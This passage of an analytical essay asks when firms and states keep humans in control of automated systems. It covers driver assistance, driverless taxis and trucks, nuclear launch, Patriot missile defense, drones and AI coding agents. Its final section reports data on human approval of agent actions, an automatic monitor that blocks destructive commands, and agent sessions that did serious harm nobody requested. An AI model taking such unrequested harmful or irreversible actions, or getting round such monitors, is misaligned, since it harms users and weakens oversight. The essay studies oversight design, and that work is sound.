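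Jessica Cicchino, who ran the study, found reasons to doubt that the extra 13 points came from driver assistance. The gain was just as large on slow roads, where drivers get little use from the system. The difference between the cars was greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with driver assistance were more likely to have good headlights. Among the BMWs, driver assistance had no significant effect on how often cars left their lane.

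These cars were five to eleven years old, and the researchers could not tell whether the system was on when a car crashed. Newer systems may do better. But IIHS president David Harkey compared driver assistance to power windows, describing it as a convenience rather than a safety feature.

In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, identified 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. This count shows that drivers stopped paying attention, but not whether they crashed more often than they would have without Autopilot. IIHS complains that NHTSA does not require complete data on crashes involving automation, which makes this harder to determine.

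### The handover problem

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a person in the driver's seat whose only job was to watch the road. According to federal investigators, the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the street, 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 100 yards away. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path.

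The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to prevent false alarms, and was relying on the driver to step in. The driver had been looking down at a phone for most of the previous six seconds and turned the wheel only a fraction of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber had put two people in each test car until late 2017, when it cut the crew to one. It had also disconnected Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it and Uber's self-driving system would not interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs. The driver added little protection by monitoring Uber's system, but simple automatic braking as a backup for an ordinary driver might have prevented the death.

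Bainbridge's argument that people are bad at watching reliable machines applies to drivers, since a car that handles 500 curves in a row gives them no reason to expect trouble at the next one. Drivers also may not know how much the car is doing. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists confusion about which mode a car is in, and mistaken ideas of what it can do, as common problems in driver-assistance crashes.

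### Why carmakers stop at driver assistance

Level 3 is supposed to solve this problem by letting the driver look away and giving them notice before they have to take over. Mercedes's Drive Pilot gave ten seconds' notice. At its top speed in Germany, 95 km/h, the car would cover about 260 meters in that time, so the system had to drive safely for that distance after it began alerting the driver.

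Level 3 also shifts responsibility for crashes from the driver toward the company. If drivers must watch the road, the law usually holds them responsible for a crash. A company that tells drivers they can read email gives up the defense that they should have been watching, and Mercedes had said it would accept responsibility while Drive Pilot was on. Britain passed a law in 2024 that will make the company behind a self-driving system responsible for how the car drives and protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for it.

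Carmakers can still be partly liable for crashes that happen while a driver is using driver assistance. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from its US cars in January 2026, according to Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its own Level 3 system and that Stellantis had shelved one in 2025. Liability could explain this, but the reports mostly point to money and customers:

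- **Demand:** German buyers paid €6,000–7,000 for systems that worked only on certain highways and often switched themselves off. BMW's head of development said in March that there was not yet enough demand to make Level 3 profitable.
- **Cost:** TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* blames mounting costs and changes among suppliers, along with the system's limited usefulness.
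- **Liability:** Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi, according to WardsAuto. Both would leave it responsible for more driving than Drive Pilot did.

A rough calculation suggests that liability for a single bad crash may be a greater threat to a carmaker with few buyers. Suppose the average car causes $600 of harm to other people each year, and its owner uses Level 3 for a tenth of the driving. If the system is as safe as the owner, the maker takes on $60 of liability a year, or $600 over ten years, which the price of the system easily covers. But one $243 million verdict comes to $24,300 per car if the company has sold 10,000 cars, and $243 per car if it has sold a million.

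The more autonomous product did not make money, so these carmakers have not practiced restraint. Mercedes replaced it with advanced driver assistance, which costs less, works on more roads and leaves the driver responsible.

### Rules for drivers and rules for trucks

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance was traveling at 116 km/h on a Chinese highway as it approached a section closed for roadworks. The system warned the driver, who took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier within a few seconds, killing three students. A car at that speed travels about 65 meters in two seconds and needs more than 110 meters to stop, including the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

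China's industry ministry responded by telling carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to test software updates properly before sending them to customers. In September it published a draft standard, intended for 2027, that would require driver-assistance systems to check that drivers are paying attention. In December it approved two Level 3 models for use on specified roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. The ministry was evidently more worried about inattentive drivers than about autonomy itself.

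In the United States, the argument over requiring a human has been fiercest for trucks. California excluded driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles finalized rules that the law firm Covington (2026) describes as the state's first route to approval for them. Trucking Dive reports that manufacturers must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the truck and the company's way of running it are safe.

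The safety case matters more than the mileage. Large trucks in the United States have fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a truck with an average record has about a 98% chance of finishing the million miles without a fatal crash. A truck three times as dangerous would still have about a 95% chance.

California's legislature had wanted a stricter rule. In 2023 and 2024 it passed bills to require a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The Teamsters union, which backed the bills, says a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and somebody has to deal with a shifting load, a burst tire or a fire. The union also wants to protect its members' jobs.

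Developers reply that drivers get tired and distracted, and that a person with nothing to do except watch may be as inattentive as the one in Tempe. They also have a large financial interest in removing the driver. Drivers' pay and benefits cost about $1 a mile, so a driverless truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would save about $100,000 before paying for the technology. It could also keep going after the 11 hours that US law lets one person drive in a shift.

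The union is right that driverless trucks have no crash record comparable to Waymo's. But its bills would have made such a record hard to act on once it existed, whereas California's new rules at least specify what companies have to show. In Texas, where the rules were much looser, Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck maker, PACCAR, asked it to. No regulator or union had required this, and Aurora said it did not need the person for safety.

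Taxi regulators have not consistently followed crash evidence either. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. Human drivers in the city would average about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance, so nobody could have known from experience whether the cars were safer.

New York, by contrast, still required a human driver after the evidence was available. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions opposed the plan, and she withdrew it in February because the legislature did not support it. This fits the view that political power keeps human drivers in place, while Arizona's decision fits the view that firms remove them as soon as they can.

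### Injuries per 100 million miles

Suppose a city requires a human driver in every taxi, and the passengers who would have taken driverless cars ride with ordinary drivers instead. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. At those rates, the rule would cause about 121 more injury crashes over 100 million miles. The table shows how much this estimate changes under less favorable assumptions, and with Waymo's own figures.

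| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Driverless | Human driver | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues' estimate | 28 | 149 | 121 |
| Upper end of their confidence interval | 48 | 149 | 101 |
| Upper end, adjusted for empty cars | 74 | 149 | 75 |
| Waymo's figures to June 2026 | 67 | 377 | 310 |

The third row raises the driverless figure by the ratio Jang found between occupied cars and all driverless cars (44% to 28%). The correction is rough because Jang's figures cover several companies and only the more serious crashes.

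A city might instead let the car drive itself and require a person to supervise it. If nothing else changed, this could make rides less safe only if supervisors made mistakes of their own. But the taxi company would then pay for both the technology and the supervisor's wage, so it would probably offer fewer rides. Even if supervisors prevented all 28 injury crashes, the rule would cause more injury crashes than it prevented if it sent more than 19% of the miles back to ordinary drivers (28 divided by 149).

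Real supervisors would prevent far fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, mainly responsible for only 10 of the 64 crashes. If supervisors prevented that share of the injury crashes and no others, the rule would do more harm than good once about 4% of the miles went back to ordinary drivers. Supervisors might also prevent some crashes that other people cause, which would raise that percentage. Nobody can measure this directly, because Waymo does not publish its supervised mileage.

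### Where a human driver is the safer choice

These numbers don't justify removing the driver from a vehicle whose maker cannot show a similar record. Other driverless-taxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for them. The results also may not apply to snow, rural roads or heavy trucks. A human driver is the safer choice there for now, because only human drivers have a known crash rate in those conditions.

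Safety also depends on how the human and the machine share the work. Emergency braking, which backs up a human driver, roughly halved one common type of crash. With driver assistance, the person has to back up the machine, and IIHS found no clear safety benefit. A trucking company that cannot yet buy a proven driverless truck would therefore probably get more safety from good automatic brakes than from a system that steers while the driver watches.

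## Weapons: does restraint survive rivalry between states?

A railroad that keeps its conductors can count on federal rules to make its rivals keep theirs. Governments have no regulator above them, so a government that requires a human decision before a weapon fires has to accept that an enemy may not. Even so, rivalry doesn't always remove human control from weapons, which would be expected to lose it among the first machines. The nuclear powers have kept people in charge of launching nuclear weapons for decades, though they have been much less strict about missile defenses and drones.

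### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union probably came closest to automating a nuclear launch. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles based in Europe could kill them within about ten minutes, before they could order a counterstrike. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, so that somebody could still retaliate if the leaders were killed.

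Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Bruce Blair, an American researcher and former missile launch officer, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. By their accounts, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. Its sensors then monitored Soviet soil for the flashes, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff. If the sensors detected explosions and contact was lost, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

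Soviet leaders had considered a version with nobody in the bunker and rejected it, according to David Hoffman's 2009 history, *The Dead Hand*. It is less clear how much the officers could decide. They may have had orders to launch once the conditions were met, which would have left them little to do except catch an obvious malfunction. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty.

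In September 1983, human judgment helped catch a false alarm. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A system like Perimeter would not have launched that night either, since it required actual explosions. Automating a launch that needed only a warning would be much more dangerous.

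In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. This narrower statement left room for AI in the warning systems a president relies on to judge whether an attack has begun. A president with ten minutes to decide would have little basis for overruling such a system, which is the problem Bainbridge saw in control rooms.

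A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision carries no penalty and is weaker than the ban on funding for automated launches that some members had proposed in 2023.

### Why automatic launch gains a state so little

States give up little by keeping these promises. The main reason to automate a launch is to save time, but the largest nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines, which could retaliate hours or days after an attack.

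Suppose an automatic system raised the chance of retaliation from 95% to 99%. Almost any enemy deterred by a 99% chance would also be deterred by a 95% chance, so the system would add little deterrence. If it also had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years would be about 5%. Other countries would suffer too, but retaliation would probably harm the launching state enough to make it regret the system, whatever its harm share λ.

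One country's automation doesn't force another country to automate, either. If Russia let a computer launch its missiles, the United States would be in more danger, but it couldn't reduce that danger by automating its own launches. So the loss from letting rivals go first, D in the inequality, is close to zero.

Nuclear launch is therefore a weaker example of restraint than it looks, because states mostly have nothing to gain from making it more autonomous. The Soviet Union in the early 1980s is a partial exception. Its leaders thought they might die before they could give an order, so they had something to gain, but by Hoffman's account they still put officers in the bunker.

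### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the version issued in January 2023. A commander might exercise that judgment in advance by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, then release a weapon that finds individual targets by itself. People often describe the directive as a requirement to keep a human in the loop, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. It also doesn't ban any class of weapon.

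The directive does require realistic testing, and training for the people who use the weapon. Senior officials must also review most weapons that would select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before use. Some defenses against sudden attacks on ships and bases are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

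The officials who review autonomous weapons thus work for the Pentagon, which wants to use them, whereas Europe's aviation regulator gains nothing from a smaller cockpit crew. The reviewers at the Pentagon still have reason to refuse an unreliable weapon, because it can kill the soldiers around it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew stops it, and a mode in which the crew must approve each shot.

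On March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado returning to Kuwait for a radar-homing missile. The aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic identification request. The battery's crew had little time and no working link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake, so they fired, killing both men aboard. About a day later, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after the plane's instruments showed it tracking the F-16. Nobody was hurt.

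The Army then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire without a deliberate order, according to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. On April 2, one battery's screens showed signs of a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and its headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready. By Scharre's account, the system was still in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough for it to fire. It hit a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

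The Army had put a person back into the process, but the crew apparently did not realize what the machine would do once they acted. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the military had trained operators to trust the software, and called for more operator involvement and control. It also noted that about 60 batteries and 41,000 aircraft flights had created millions of chances for a mistake. Even a very accurate system could have a record like this one, since one error per million chances would produce two shootdowns in two million.

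The Patriot kept its automatic mode because some targets arrive too fast for a crew to approve every shot. An aircraft flying at 250 meters a second takes four minutes to cover 60 kilometers, while a ballistic missile falling at two kilometers a second takes 30 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together and the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, it can approve only three shots in that time. It makes sense to require human approval against aircraft and let the system act alone against missiles, provided it can tell them apart, which it failed to do in 2003.

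### How jamming rewards autonomy

In Ukraine both armies use small attack drones that a pilot steers by video from the drone's camera. Jammers can break the radio link between drone and pilot, and they work best near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and close to the jammer. Hills and buildings also block the signal when the drone flies low. So a drone can travel for kilometers under control and then lose the link in the last few hundred meters.

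One remedy is software that finishes the attack after the pilot picks a vehicle on the screen. The drone tracks the vehicle's image and steers into the vehicle even if the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

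Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and the software and processor add $100. If they raise the success rate from 15% to 75%, the amount an army spends on drones for each hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. A commander without this technology is at a severe disadvantage against an enemy that has it, so D is large.

In this example a person still chooses the target. But the camera and processor that follow a chosen tank could also search for tanks, which would let an army fly more drones than it has pilots. This would also raise the chance of hitting an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. The army would bear only part of the harm from such mistakes, because it might lose its own soldiers but foreign civilians can rarely hold it accountable.

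Armies can also overcome jamming without autonomy. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, and Ukraine followed. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and sometimes snags, but the success of these drones shows that armies want drones that reach their targets, whether or not a human is steering.

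### What governments agreed to in late 2026

On November 21, 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to develop rules within two years for weapons that work with little or no human oversight, but they did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties to the weapons convention must agree, so any one can block a text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a report in the *Guardian*, says seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push for a treaty within a year.

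Countries split partly according to what they had to lose. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant states included those "that have the technology". A country without autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them, and may become safer if its stronger neighbors do the same.

Some observers want the willing countries to negotiate separately. Campaigners took this approach with the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Five NATO countries bordering Russia kept the ban for years, then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

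The United States and China have made a looser promise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would let each side build a drone that chooses which truck to hit, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

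Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new limits on AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. These measures may prove more useful than the promise to keep humans in charge. If one side's drone attacked by mistake, its government could quickly tell the other that nobody had ordered the attack, though this would help only if the other government believed it.

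The Pentagon is also reorganizing to buy and use many more drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. Officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7 and to discuss the command's powers with Congress before then. The command's mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", or making an enemy spend more than the United States does.

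The new command does not conflict with Bessent's account, and many unmanned weapons have remote pilots. But pilots will be one of the main costs for an army that plans to use drones by the thousand, so the command will have a strong reason to want weapons that need fewer pilots.

### A supplier that refused

A company that makes the software could also insist on human control. Anthropic tried this in early 2026. Its contracts allowed the US military to use Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, Anthropic refused on February 26, and Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain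 risk on March 3. Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

On the evening of the deadline, Anthropic's rival OpenAI took the work, announcing a deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the deal has the same two conditions that Anthropic had insisted on. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI lists three limits, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and claims that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's did.

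The department may have found OpenAI's version easier to accept because of its wording. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman describing the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force" and saying the department already "reflects" it in law and policy. A commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving its targets. If the limit goes no further than existing policy, it permits whatever Directive 3000.09 permits, and the department can change the directive.

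Anthropic sued over the blacklisting, and the courts have disagreed. Hegseth had acted under two laws, and in August Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. She also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court upheld the other designation, 2–1. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

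On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The case only partly meets the conditions for restraint. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so by its own account the more autonomous option did not work. The company says the designation that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In most industries R, the revenue a firm loses when customers object, helps keep the human in place. Here the customer objected to the limit, so R gave the company a reason to drop it.

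One supplier's refusal also costs the buyer little if others will sell. Suppose the best model is worth $100 million a year to an army and the second best $90 million. The army loses $10 million a year if only the maker of the best model refuses, but $100 million if every maker does. Suppliers could therefore hold out much better together. OpenAI's statement that several leading companies broadly share its limits suggests some common ground, but each company would know that a rival could win the contract by reading the limits more loosely.

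The department's best argument is that elected officials and commanders should decide which lawful weapons the country uses, because a private company answers to neither voters nor the chain of command. Anthropic could reply that any supplier may refuse a sale, and that it knows better than its customer how often its model fails. Lin's ruling is compatible with both arguments, since a government can buy elsewhere without punishing the company that refused. But because the government can buy elsewhere, a supplier's refusal can't replace a rule that binds the army.

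### Why launch control has held better

| | Nuclear launch | Missile defense and drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes, or days with submarines | Often seconds |
| Gain from removing the human | Small | Large |
| Loss if only a rival does it | Little that copying would recover | More missiles get through, more drones fail |
| Can outsiders see the change? | Rarely | Rarely |

Speed matters only when a slower decision loses something. A nuclear attack could arrive within minutes, but a state with hidden submarines can take longer to answer, while a ship's crew has to stop an incoming missile before it hits. The need for speed is why militaries accepted automatic defenses long before modern AI. The US Navy put the Phalanx, a gun that finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, on its ships in 1980.

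Outsiders have difficulty seeing how much autonomy a state allows in either nuclear command or drones. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Blair described it publicly only in 1993, eight years after it entered service. An investigator who recovers a drone might find a processor capable of choosing targets, but could not tell whether soldiers had let it do so. Inspectors can count missile silos from space, and limits on AI computation would at least apply to large data centers, but a rule requiring human approval applies to a software setting. Armies could keep sealed records of who approved each strike, though they would have to trust an enemy or a third party to read them.

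A government could probably cheat on either kind of promise without getting caught. It has little reason to cheat on nuclear launch but a strong reason to cheat on drones during a war. So the difference in what a state gains by cheating is the best explanation for why restraint has lasted for nuclear launch but has been partial from the start for drones.

It also means the nuclear promise could weaken. If new sensors made submarines easy to find, a government might again fear losing its missiles before anyone could decide to use them, much as Soviet leaders feared being killed before they could order a strike. For drones, engineers may have a better chance than diplomats of keeping human pilots in control. A radio link that jammers could not break would make that much easier, although an army short of pilots would still be tempted to use autonomous drones.

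## AI agents at work: what do firms choose when no rule requires a human?

Most companies that use AI agents to write software or process paperwork decide for themselves how often a person has to approve what an agent does. They have no rule comparable to the Pentagon's directive on how much human judgment a weapon needs.

### How far agents go before a person steps in

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 agents that companies were already using or piloting, the most used of which had more than a million daily users. The builders of 60 of these agents reported how many steps their agent took before a person had to intervene. Of those 60 agents, 68% took at most ten steps, and 47% took fewer than five.

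Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinics get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each task by itself but cannot change the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no outside damage.

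For about two-thirds of these agents, response times of minutes or longer were acceptable, and teams said that agents this slow still worked ten times as fast as people. This counts against Gwern's prediction that waiting for human approval would become a crippling disadvantage. If a request sits in a queue overnight anyway, a reviewer can spend five minutes checking it without making the customer wait longer.

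The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and companies that agree to discuss their agents may be more careful than others. The models also date from 2025, so the step counts are probably out of date.

Coding agents already had more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about a million actions that customers' agents took using the company's Claude models, along with sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. It counted any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of those actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

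People were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in complex ones, probably because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical. A model made all these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff checked the work later.

In Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before shrinking somewhat. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic inferred that people had been giving the models less freedom than the models could handle.

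### More experience, fewer approvals

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action, unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each action in advance to watching for problems. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times. The agent did some of the checking itself, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

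Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, with about five when the user was a novice at the task and about twelve when the user was an expert. An expert's instructions are presumably more precise, so the agent can get further before it needs help.

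People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Many users chose for themselves how much autonomy to give the agent, which Feng and colleagues treat as a choice for its designers. The study left out agents that run with nobody in the conversation, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use, so these figures understate how much agents do alone.

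### Why people stop checking

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of approval requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Bainbridge's account of bored operators would predict. They may have been less careful than they would be at work because the code wasn't their own, but they also knew that someone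 was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

Checking also takes time, and it prevents less damage as models improve. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage, and a programmer paid $60 an hour takes ten seconds to read each request, which costs about 17 cents. The table shows how much damage each check prevents on average.

| Damage prevented per check | Reviewer catches everything | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
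|---|---|---|
| One dangerous command in 10,000 | 50 cents | 7 cents |
| One in 100,000 | 5 cents | 0.7 cents |

With the less reliable model, checking is worth 17 cents only if the reviewer pays attention. If errors are ten times rarer, even a perfect reviewer costs more than the damage they prevent. But if a mistake would do $5 million of damage, the inattentive reviewer is well worth paying with the less reliable model, because each check prevents $68 of damage on average. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

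Users were much more critical of plans than of individual commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Plans come up less often and give the user more information about what the agent will do, so reading them is a better use of time than reading commands.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started with approval requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command. Without automatic checking, therefore, there would often have been no checking.

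Under the new default, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The program caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among business customers who adopted it, users completed about 25% more pieces of code for review, though the keenest users may have adopted it first.

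Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. People may have chosen human approval for riskier work, which would make human approval look worse than it is. Anthropic gains from heavier use of its agent and commissioned or ran these tests itself, so outside replication would be valuable. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss easily.

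If those results hold up, ΔH in the inequality is negative for the average user, and dropping human approval saves time and prevents damage.

### Unreliable agents and confidential data

Reliability was still the biggest obstacle for the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance.

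Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete ten steps without an error 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. It makes sense for a firm to stop this agent for a check every ten steps. If the agent's error rate fell to one in 1,000, it could take a hundred steps with the same 90% chance of success, and the firm would have much less reason to keep stopping it.

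Firms also have trouble finding out how reliable an agent is. A coding agent can test its work within minutes, but the clinic's insurance agent may make a mistake that nobody discovers until a patient's treatment is delayed or the clinic loses money. About three-quarters of the builders who answered relied on people to check results.

Confidential data is another reason for caution, since 69% of the agents could retrieve it. Some firms gave an agent only the access rights of the employee using it. Others gave agents read-only access to a system. One agent, for example, investigates software faults and writes reports, and engineers make the repairs. Agents that dealt with outside customers often needed human approval at critical steps.

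Contracts limit autonomy less than one might expect. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used them mainly to stop the model's supplier from training on their data, such as medical records. Such a contract doesn't require anyone to approve an agent's actions, and it may increase the use of agents, because a clinic that has one can more safely give an agent its records.

### When insurers won't pay

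Insurers could make firms more cautious by refusing to cover AI's mistakes. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of, or attributable to, generative AI". Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes some insurers' broader exclusions, which remove cover whenever AI is involved.

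Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the standard exclusions. But Insurance Journal (2026) says it may be unclear how widely insurers use them at least until policies come up for renewal. Both articles rely heavily on Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM who works on insurance disputes, so they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide change than two independent reports would be.

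Suppose a firm's AI agents do $100,000 of expected harm a year, and its insurer has been paying 80% of that without charging extra for AI. If the insurer then excludes AI harm from the policy, the firm's expected bill rises from $20,000 to $100,000. Its harm share λ rises from 0.2 to 1, which gives it a much stronger reason to avoid mistakes.

But that reason has little to do with autonomy. The wording Fenwick describes seems to apply equally to an agent that acted alone and to an employee who followed bad advice from a chatbot. A firm can respond by using less AI or buying separate cover, but keeping a person in charge doesn't exempt it from the exclusion. A lower premium for firms that supervise their agents would encourage supervision more directly. Fenwick compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers first excluded and later covered under specialized policies. Insurers that sell similar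 policies for AI will probably want to know how firms supervise their agents.

### What OpenAI did after its agents misbehaved

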